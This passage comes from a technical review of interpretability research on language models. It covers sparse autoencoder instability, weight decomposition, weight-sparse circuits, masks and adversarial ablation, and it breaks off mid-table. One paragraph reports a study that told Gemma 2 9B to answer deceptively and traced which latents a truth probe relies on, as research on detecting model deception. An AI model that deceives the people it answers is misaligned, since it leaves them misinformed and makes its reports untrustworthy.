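In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the general latent. In the SAE with 131,072, the general latent was active on them again, alongside the specific ones. But the largest SAE also had 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the one with 2,048. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the general latent's activity no longer dipped. The dip therefore seems to have been caused by too few latents being active at once, rather than by the size of the SAE. The result comes from embeddings of whole texts, so it may not hold for the residual stream of a language model.

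There is little evidence on how a feature's frequency affects absorption. *C²R* (2026) compares absorption across the 26 letters in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Common letters had slightly more absorption than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.40, and the rates for Q, J and X were below 0.1. The ordinary correlation was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. With only 26 letters, this evidence is too weak to show whether frequency raises or lowers absorption.

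### Training the SAE again

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If a latent reflects how the model is organised, SAEs trained with different seeds should all have it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

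The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones) and had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. They also responded to different things, with the word "substring" appearing in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, and "phrase" in those of 4.1% and 32.0%.

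These results complicate the hypothesis that grammatical and functional features are isolated. Punctuation and word fragments were typical of the unstable latents, whereas syntactic roles, constructions and broader groups of meanings were more typical of the stable ones. Some punctuation latents may still be stable. A latent for all commas, for example, would be active far more often than most of the unstable ones, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report results for commas separately.

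The unstable latents still spanned much the same subspace in each SAE. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none counts as reappearing. The model's information about surface form could therefore lie in a consistent subspace even though no single latent for it reappears across SAEs.

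Agreement is even lower among the latents that seem most important. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they ablated each one. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The result depended strongly on the type of SAE. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 that had a match in another run:

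| Model | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

Delisle and Tan trace the disagreement to massive activations, huge values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. In GPT-2, these values put 97% of the variance along one direction. A single latent with an activation of 10 could represent that direction, but two latents at 60° on either side of it, each with an activation of 10, would reconstruct it equally well because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't favour the single latent as long as the number of active latents stays within its limit, so different runs produce different combinations. Ablating one latent in such a combination does a lot of damage because the remaining sideways parts no longer cancel. An L1 penalty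 favours the single latent because its total activation is 10 instead of 20.

The Gated SAE is a clear test of this explanation. It computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and its usual penalty doesn't act on the parameters that set only the strength. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the strength in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 11% to 98%. The number of active latents rose only from 56.8 to 59.9, and the reconstruction outside the dominant direction improved slightly. A similar penalty raised the share for a TopK SAE from 6.4% to 94.9%.

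Despite the rise to 98%, the SAE may not have found 50 linguistic features, because 73% of the top 50 latents in the TopK experiment still pointed partly along the dominant direction. Even when Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in the models with the problem, compared with 73% to 99.5% of the top 50.

They also tested whether the top 50 latents could control the choice between "is" and "are". Choosing five of the original top 50 never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded the latents aligned with the dominant direction, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%. So the latents ranked most important in an SAE may have little to do with grammar, even when the model handles agreement well.

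The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as recurring only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% of the latents recurred for a BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK) and 47% for a ReLU SAE. With 5 million, only 2% and 28% did. One recurring latent responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". Another latent was described as medical in the small-data SAE, but its nearest counterpart in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

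### What "the pronoun latent" can mean

A pronoun latent belongs to one SAE, with a particular layer, size, sparsity and seed, so the phrase "the pronoun latent" wrongly suggests that the language model itself has one for an SAE to find. A larger or sparser SAE might replace it with latents for "she", "they" and "it", or leave it active on all pronouns except those in some common phrase. An SAE trained with another seed might have a pronoun latent with a different direction and a different set of exceptions.

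None of these studies followed a pronoun latent from one SAE to another, so we don't know how often this happens. Pronouns are common, and the stable latents in GPT-2 include many for syntactic roles, so a pronoun latent may well be more reproducible than most. To test this, researchers would have to train several SAEs and check whether each has a latent with a similar direction that is active on the same pronouns. A similar direction isn't enough, because absorption can change which tokens activate a latent. If only the subspace recurs, it would be more accurate to say that the model has a pronoun subspace, which each SAE divides differently.

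## Does the same pattern appear when the model's weights are decomposed?

Decomposing the model's weights is one way to check whether these patterns come from the SAE. *Paper Summary*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives another reason to do it: the weights carry out the model's computations, while activations are only the inputs and outputs of those computations.

Part of the same pattern appears in the weights. One small model has components for the word "it", for newlines and for conjunctions. But the model has at least 14 components for punctuation in a single matrix, and there is hardly any evidence on whether topics have their own components.

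### From a weight matrix to subcomponents

Braun and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder, which training keeps small:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. For an input $x$, its output is $u_c$ multiplied by the dot product of $v_c$ and $x$. With $v_c = (1, 0, 2)$ and $x = (3, 1, 1)$, the dot product is 5 and the output is $5u_c$. The directions $v_c$ and $u_c$ correspond roughly to the encoder template and decoder direction of an SAE latent. Unlike in the singular value decomposition, the directions don't have to be perpendicular, so there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which may be needed if the model uses superposition.

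The match is rarely exactly zero, so nearly every subcomponent does something on every token. The sparsity comes from the learned number between 0 and 1 for how much a subcomponent is needed on a token, called its causal importance, $g$. A second network predicts it from the model's activations, and a value of 0 means that one could remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output. Training minimises the sum of these values, each raised to a power *p*:

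$$\sum_c |g_c|^p$$

The output must also stay close to the original when training weakens or removes the unimportant subcomponents in various combinations. A further penalty on subcomponents that are important on many tokens favours those with a narrow role.

The four-layer model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has 28 million of its 67 million parameters outside the embedding. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million:

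| Layer | Live subcomponents | In use at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The model uses about 2% of its live subcomponents at each position. The decomposition leaves the embedding matrix whole, so a feature that depends only on a token's identity can have a subcomponent only in a later matrix that reads it.

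### Grammatical subcomponents in one attention layer

An attention layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position attends to earlier ones, the value matrix selects the information to move, and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream. In layer 1, the second of the four, these matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 live subcomponents. Braun and colleagues describe several that seem easy to interpret:

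| Matrix | What activates the subcomponent |
|---|---|
| Query | Linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain" |
| Key | The word "it", with or without a capital |
| Key | "There", "here" and "it" |
| Key | Newlines and the marker at the end of a text |
| Key | Punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and" |
| Value | "And", "or", "but" and "&" |
| Value | Words for time and, more weakly, place, such as "December", "2002" and "South" |
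| Output | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

Weight decomposition found a subcomponent for "and", "or" and "but", whereas the study of dense SAE latents had found no dense latent for conjunctions. The subcomponent covers a whole grammatical class, although a small one. The evidence is a set of texts on which it is active, with no measure of how many conjunctions it misses.

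The subcomponent for time and place is closer to meaning than to grammar, since the words it covers have nothing in common on the surface. By contrast, a subcomponent in the first MLP layer is active on female names and words about women, but also in unrelated contexts, many of them scientific. None of these examples concerns a topic like medicine, but this is weak evidence about whether topics have their own subcomponents, because Braun and colleagues were studying how attention works in an early layer.

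### Attention to the last syntactic boundary

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score, the number that determines how much position *t* attends to an earlier position *s*. For one attention head, and up to a constant factor, the score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c\cdot x_t)\;\big(u_c^{\top} R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'}\cdot x_s)$$

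Here *c* is a query subcomponent, *c′* is a key subcomponent, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between positions *t* and *s*. A pair contributes only if the query subcomponent is active at *t*, the key subcomponent is active at *s*, and their vectors have a nonzero dot product after the rotation.

One query subcomponent, number 316, is causally important on 96.7% of tokens. It fits best at short distances with key subcomponent 329, which is also important almost everywhere, so this pair directs attention to the tokens just before the current one. The same query subcomponent also pairs with key subcomponent 119, the one for punctuation, brackets and common words, which is important on 16% of tokens. This pair fits better at longer distances and directs attention to earlier commas, full stops and newlines. With invented scores, the last word of a short text might attend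 to the earlier ones like this:

| Scores from "smiled" | She | left | . | Then | he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-token pair (316 and 329) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Boundary pair (316 and 119) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The boundary pair works across several attention heads at once. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, and two others attend to boundaries only a few tokens back. Someone who studied the heads separately would find several partial boundary detectors, where the decomposition has one pair.

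Braun and colleagues suggest that the model uses this information to close brackets, continue a list in the same style, and track whether text is inside a quotation. The evidence for the boundary pair is its scores and example texts. The evidence for the recent-token pair is stronger, because ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query subcomponents had little effect.

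The value matrix determines what the model copies from a boundary. Braun and colleagues list the value subcomponents most likely to be important together with key subcomponent 119. There are 17 of them, and the labels of 14 concern punctuation or layout. Some are fairly narrow:

- commas and semicolons
- full stops, and the dots in computer code
- opening brackets and quotation marks
- closing brackets
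- newlines and indentation

Others have broad labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "punctuation and symbols" and "structural punctuation and syntax symbols". So punctuation as a whole is spread across multiple components in this matrix, much as apostrophes were spread across features in Cunningham and colleagues' SAE.

Part of the reason is that a rank-one subcomponent always writes along the same direction, so it can change only the strength of what it writes. If later layers need commas, full stops and newlines to produce outputs in three independent directions, the value matrix needs at least three subcomponents. Braun and colleagues also have a method for grouping subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. One group contains subcomponents for left angle brackets from the value matrices of two layers. Such a group may be a better match for "the component for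 punctuation" than any single subcomponent, but the researchers rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

### "It is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 308, the one for linking verbs, shows why activation and causal importance can differ. It has a high activation on most linking verbs, but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here":

| Phrase | Activation on the verb | Usually important there? |
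|---|---|---|
| it is | High | Yes |
| there is | High | Yes |
| she is | High | No |

The formula for the attention score explains the difference. A query subcomponent affects the output only through the key subcomponents it interacts with, and this one interacts mainly with two. Key subcomponent 218 is active on "it", and key subcomponent 485 is most active on "there" but also on "here" and "it". In "she is", neither is active on "she", so the query subcomponent has little effect. Its role in the model is therefore narrower than representing linking verbs, which is what its activations alone would suggest.

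The two pairs overlap on "it", though the pair with 485 contributes less there. In one text it misses the "it" in "make it probable", which the pair with 218 detects. Neither pair corresponds exactly to a grammatical construction. Linguists distinguish the "it" in "it is unusual", which refers to nothing, from the "it" in "it is mine", which refers to a thing. Key subcomponent 218 is important for both kinds, but tends to be more important for the first. The pair with 218 can also link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so it is better described as detecting the word "it" somewhere before a linking verb than as detecting a particular use of "it".

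Some of the information the model then copies is different. One value subcomponent, labelled as responding to "there", "where" and "here", is likely to be important together with 485 but not with 218. Several others are likely to be important with both, including one for pronouns and determiners (words such as "the" and "this"). Among these examples, that one comes closest to a general pronoun component, but it isn't specific to pronouns.

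### Do subcomponents split?

Braun and colleagues argue that their method avoids feature splitting because the unimportant subcomponents stay in the weights and the output must be correct whether they are on or off.

A decomposition of the weights can find several apostrophe subcomponents, but only if the model itself treats the contexts differently. An SAE can split a single mechanism. If a model has one mechanism that writes 1 unit on every apostrophe, an SAE could replace it with four latents, each of which writes 1 unit in one context and nothing in the others. Suppose a weight decomposition instead had four subcomponents that all read the same apostrophe direction and each write 1 unit, with only one marked as important in any context. Leaving the other three on would make the output 4 units, so the decomposition would fail. If each wrote a quarter of a unit, all four would be important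 on every apostrophe, so splitting would make the decomposition less sparse.

To test this, the researchers repeated the decomposition with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents, and counted how many were active at least once in a million tokens. The count, sparsity and reconstruction quality all stayed about the same. They also trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The number of live transcoder latents grew as the dictionary size increased from about 4,000 to 32,000, and a further check indicated that the extra latents were split versions of those in smaller dictionaries.

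This is an advantage over SAEs. The count of 14 punctuation subcomponents is less likely to result from the choice of dictionary size, and a larger decomposition probably wouldn't have many more. But even the smallest run had room for about 19,500 subcomponents, almost twice as many as the main decomposition used. The test therefore shows that spare capacity doesn't cause splitting, but not what happens when there are too few subcomponents. Different runs could also find different subcomponents even if the count is stable.

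### Training a model with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model that needs no decomposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

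The zeros in the weights make individual coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, special in a way they aren't in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros. Channels can therefore have their own meanings. Each neuron also connects to only a few channels, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they used a learned mask to search for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel, and its edges are nonzero weights. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model equally good at predicting code.

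### How the model closes a quotation

One task is to close a Python string with the right type of quotation mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely. For example, if the unfinished line `print('hello` is split into the tokens `print`, `('` and `hello`, the correct next token is `')`.

1. The embedding of `('` enters the residual stream.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another gives the type, with a positive value for `("` and a negative one for `('`.
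3. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron as its key. The query is about the same at every position, so the last token attends to whichever earlier token has a high key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head uses the output of the second neuron as its value, and copies it to the last token.
5. A negative value there makes `')` more likely, and a positive one makes `")` more likely.

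With a detector value of 1 and an attention score of 5 on the opening mark, and zero on the other tokens, the invented numbers would be:

| | `print` | `('` | `hello` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attention from `hello` | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 |

The value copied to `hello` is then −0.987. If the string had opened with `("`, it would be +0.987.

This circuit connects two kinds of component that SAE studies had found only separately. The detector is active on the quotation mark itself. The attention head uses the detector's output to produce a signal that is active across the quoted text, like the GPT-2 latent for text inside quotation marks.

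The researchers also examined one node of the attention head's output on a wider range of code. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, so its value shows whether a string is open and which type of quote it uses. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so an SAE would need at least two latents for the same information. The node is one of the cleanest components for a linguistic feature in any of these studies, but Gao and colleagues picked it as an example and say that not all nodes are as specific.

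The circuit also doesn't fully explain how the model handles quotation marks. The task includes only strings that open directly after a parenthesis, because `("` and `('` are always single tokens in this model. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The others presumably serve other purposes, perhaps including handling strings that open in other ways.

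Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, which they chose partly because the circuits looked simple. Another circuit, which counts nested brackets, uses six channels with 283 connections, and they think it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Even in these models, the circuits for more complex tasks contain nodes that have several functions.

To see whether ordinary models work similarly, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. The sparse model learned a similar circuit for quotation marks. They gave it a double-quoted string, changed the type channel to its single-quote value, and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the sparse model's training rewarded it for matching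 the dense one.

### Machine-written descriptions

Braun and colleagues used a language model to write most of their labels, because there are thousands of subcomponents, too many for people to describe. They found several mistakes in the labels. Those for two query subcomponents didn't mention that they activate mainly just after the first token of a text, and the one for an MLP subcomponent didn't mention that it is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. The count of 14 punctuation subcomponents depends on labels written by a language model.

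The researchers also tested how coherent the subcomponents are without using the labels. They showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored causal importances below 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders. By this measure, decomposing the weights doesn't produce clearly more interpretable components than an SAE-like method, though it has other advantages.

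Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a stricter test for descriptions of single weights. They removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One such rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

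$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

*L* is the model's prediction loss. They repeated the calculation with the weight restored only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. For example, if the loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 without the weight, 2.001 with the weight restored under the rule, and 2.008 with it restored everywhere else, then the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens.

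Many rules passed on the text that the language model had used to write them, but far fewer did so reliably on ten samples of new text:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

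The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse weights are clearly easier to describe, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no simple rule that holds up when tested. The test also covered only MLP weights, so it doesn't apply to the attention head that closes quotations. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% in Pythia is also a reason to be cautious about labels that nobody has checked on new text, including those of SAE latents.

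### Small models

Decomposing the weights also introduces reconstruction errors, as SAEs do. When Braun and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero at each position, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. This is close to the result for GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE. The weight decomposition replaced every layer and the SAE only one, but the comparison can't show which method is better because GPT-4 is a much larger model.

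The main limitation of all these results is that the models are small. A four-layer model may lack the more abstract components of a larger one, and Braun and colleagues suspect that a better model would have better detectors for "it is" and "there is". A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as a problem. Gao and colleagues also trained their models only on Python, in which quotation marks follow stricter rules than in English prose.

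Studying one linguistic feature may not require decomposing a whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs, and leave everything else to one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. They also applied the method to a 12-layer model. Using the method on medical text and on ordinary text full of pronouns could show whether a topic really takes more subcomponents than a grammatical class.

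## Does choosing components with a sparse mask favour ones that are sharply on or off?

Learned masks set how much of each component to keep. If they favour components that are sharply on or off, they could make grammar look more isolated than it is, because many grammatical features are either present or absent, while a text can be more or less medical.

The penalty that keeps a mask sparse pushes the mask's values towards 0 and 1. There is much less evidence that it favours components whose activations are sharply on or off. A more serious problem is that a mask can reproduce a prediction with a few components even when the model uses many more to make it.

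### Mask, activation and linguistic feature

A mask value, a component's activation and a linguistic feature can each be sharp or graded, and they don't have to match. Braun and colleagues give an example from their four-layer model. One subcomponent in the third layer is important mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it behaves as follows:

| | First "like" | "do" | Second "like" |
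|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word a verb? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation | 19.1 | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| Causal importance | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A sharp mask is weak evidence that the component itself is sharply on or off. The importance is sharp and matches the grammar, but the activation varies by degree, so anyone who looked only at the importances might mistake the component for a switch. The two can also disagree completely, as with the linking-verb subcomponent that is strongly active in "she is" but usually unimportant there.

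### How a mask is learned

Before SAEs became common, *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) learned masks over the weights or hidden units of BERT, an older language model from Google, to separate syntax from meaning. Because those masks were binary by design, they couldn't show whether a unit's role was a matter of degree.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, learned a mask over the latents of an SAE. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They also had a linear probe for whether a statement is true, which gives a score called the margin. They used the mask to find which of the SAE's 16,384 latents the margin depends on:

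1. Give each latent a free parameter $\theta_i$, and convert it to a mask value with the sigmoid function, $m_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. All the parameters start at 0, so all the mask values start at 0.5.
2. Multiply each latent's contribution to the margin by its mask value, and add up the results.
3. Adjust the parameters to bring this total closer to the true margin, while penalising the sum of the mask values.
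4. Repeat for 400 steps, then rank the latents by mask value.

If $M(x)$ is the true margin on statement *x* and $c_i(x)$ is latent *i*'s contribution, both divided by the margin's standard deviation, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean}_x\Big(M(x)-\sum_i m_i\,c_i(x)\Big)^2 + 0.01\sum_i m_i$$

Only 30 latents ended with a mask value above 0.5. Ablating the top 16 changed the model's answer on 17.6% of statements, compared with 6.1% for the 16 latents whose directions best matched the probe and 0.8% for 16 random latents. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed the answer on 18.1%, only slightly more than ablating the top 16.

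So a mask can find latents that affect the model's output, even though Tiwari and colleagues trained this one to preserve the probe's margin instead. The 17.6% may look slightly better than it should, because they trained the mask on the full set of statements. The result also doesn't show whether the 16 latents are sharply on or off, because the mask ranks latents by their contribution, which depends on both their direction and their activation.

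### How the penalty sharpens the mask

A simplified example with one component shows how the penalty affects the mask. Suppose that removing the component completely would do an amount of damage *a* to the output, and that the damage grows with the square of the share removed. The best mask value *m* then minimises

$$a\,(1-m)^2 + 0.5\,m^p$$

The power *p* sets the shape of the penalty. With *p* = 1, as in the loss above, the solution is *m* = 1 − 0.25/*a*, or 0 if that is negative. These are the best mask values for three components under four penalties:

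| | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| *p* = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0 |

With *p* = 2, every component keeps part of its strength. With *p* = 1, very weak components get a mask value of 0, but the rest still have graded values. With *p* = 0.5, the best mask value stays at 0 as *a* rises to about 0.46 and then jumps to 0.67, so no component can have a value in between. This happens because the penalty on a small mask value is large relative to the value itself. A mask value of 0.25 incurs half the penalty of a mask value of 1, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

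The three components differ only in how much damage removing them does, and nothing in the example makes any of them sharply on or off. The gap in the mask values comes entirely from the penalty.

Braun and colleagues used a penalty that becomes sharper during training. Its power *p* falls linearly from 2 to 0.4 over 400,000 steps, so it is below 1 for the last 150,000. They start high because this makes training easier, and end low because a small power comes closer to counting the important subcomponents. When they later searched for the subcomponents behind single predictions, they used a power of 0.3. They also cut the importances off at 0 and 1, so values can reach either limit exactly, whereas a sigmoid only gets close. We therefore expect this method to give mostly sharp importances even if the subcomponents' real effects are graded.

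### Sharp and graded components

Whether a mask favours sharp components probably depends on whether it has one value per component for a whole dataset or a separate value on every token. Tiwari and colleagues learned one value per latent for the whole dataset. In their loss, if the latents' contributions are unrelated to each other, the damage *a* from removing a latent is the average of its squared contribution. Three invented components with the same average show what follows:

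| Contribution | Average square | Share kept by a mask for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on 4% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 2.83 on half the tokens, otherwise 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Anything from 0 to 3.46, all equally likely | 4 | 73% |

A mask with one value for the whole dataset would treat all three components the same, because *a* is 4 for each. The last column assumes a mask that can change on every token, with a penalty of 5 for each token where it keeps the component. The best mask then keeps the component only where its squared contribution is above 5. The two sharp components lose nothing, while the graded one loses all its values below 2.24, which make up 27% of its total squared contribution.

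Braun and colleagues estimate a separate importance for every token, so their method could have this bias. They also train the subcomponents together with the importances, so the penalty can change the subcomponents themselves instead of just choosing among them. Their penalty on frequently important subcomponents adds to this effect. For a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on *n* tokens and 0 elsewhere, it is proportional to

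$$n\,\log_2(1+n)$$

A subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens therefore adds about 9,967, while two subcomponents, each important on 500 tokens, together add about 8,969. This is meant to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. Some earlier decompositions seem to have had subcomponents with two such jobs, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones.

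This penalty favours components that matter on only a few tokens, but those components need not be sharply on or off. A component could matter only in medical text and still vary in strength from one medical passage to another.

Neither study directly tests whether masks prefer sharp components to graded ones. To test this, researchers could pair sharp and graded latents from the same SAE that do similar damage when ablated, learn masks with several values of *p*, and check whether the masks keep the sharp latent of each pair more often. They would need to test dataset-wide and token-by-token masks separately, since the example suggests that only token-by-token masks have this bias.

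### Rounding the importances

Braun and colleagues did test how much it matters that some importances are graded. They ran the decomposed model with several kinds of mask and measured its prediction loss on new text. None of the masked versions includes the small remainder that the subcomponents leave out:

| Mask on each subcomponent | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
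| 1 for every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| A random value between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if its importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if its importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Its importance, unrounded | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if its importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss.

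If every importance were exactly 0 or 1, the last four rows would have the same loss. They differ by up to 0.08, so some importances are in between and have a measurable effect. Most of that effect comes from values between 0.1 and 0.5, since raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds another 0.07.

Rounding every nonzero importance up to 1 gives a lower loss than the graded values do (2.94 against 2.99). This doesn't show that the subcomponents are binary, because rounding up also restores more of each one and so brings the weights closer to the original. That would probably lower the loss even if the subcomponents' effects were graded. The cut at 0.5, by contrast, removes subcomponents that are still partly needed. An importance of 0.4 means that one can reduce the subcomponent to 40% of its strength but no further, and this cut removes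 it completely.

The "unimportant" subcomponents also matter together. Removing all those with an importance of 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, and restoring them at random strengths reverses some of that increase. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a largely binary distinction between subcomponents whose effects actually vary continuously. They suggest replacing the importances with a cut-off for each subcomponent, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one.

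### Adversarial ablation

Plain masking removes all the components outside the chosen set at once, which can hide components that cancel each other. Suppose three components affect the model's score for "her": A adds 4, B adds 5 and C subtracts 5. Removing B and C together leaves the score at 4, so a mask could keep only A and reproduce the output exactly. But removing only C raises the score to 9, and removing only B lowers it to −1. An account of the model that left out B and C would therefore miss the effect of editing either one alone.

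Adversarial ablation looks for combinations like these. Braun and colleagues give each subcomponent a mask that depends on its importance *g* and a number *r* between 0 and 1:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

The mask can take any value from the importance up to 1, so it is always 1 when the importance is 1, between 0.4 and 1 when it is 0.4, and anywhere from 0 to 1 when it is 0. An optimiser then adjusts all the values of *r* in small steps to make the output differ as much as possible from the original. Training also uses random values of *r*, but these measure typical damage and can miss a rare combination that ruins the output.

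An unrestricted adversary would be too strict. If 100 unused components each push the output up or down by 0.1 at random, together they typically shift it by only about 1, because most of the pushes cancel. An adversary that kept only the 50 or so upward pushes would shift it by about 5, even though the model doesn't rely on any of them. To reduce this problem when evaluating a decomposition, Braun and colleagues make the adversary use the same *r* for a subcomponent on every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that recur across texts.

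Even with this restriction, Braun and colleagues' decomposition withstands only a mild attack. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps of the attack, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the output drastically. Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should be robust to the ablations people would realistically want to make.

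### "The princess lost her crown"

The clearest demonstration of what plain masks miss involves a pronoun. After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, Braun and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction. With plain masking, only six subcomponents remained, and they form two pathways:

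- Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". Two more in the last attention layer carry the information that the word is female to "lost".
- Two subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

This looks like a complete explanation of how the model chooses the pronoun. It even works on a similar sentence, because the same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But it fails when an adversary controls the other subcomponents. The table compares it with the set that remained when the researchers learned the importances under random and adversarial masks:

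| Probability of "her" | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importances used directly as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
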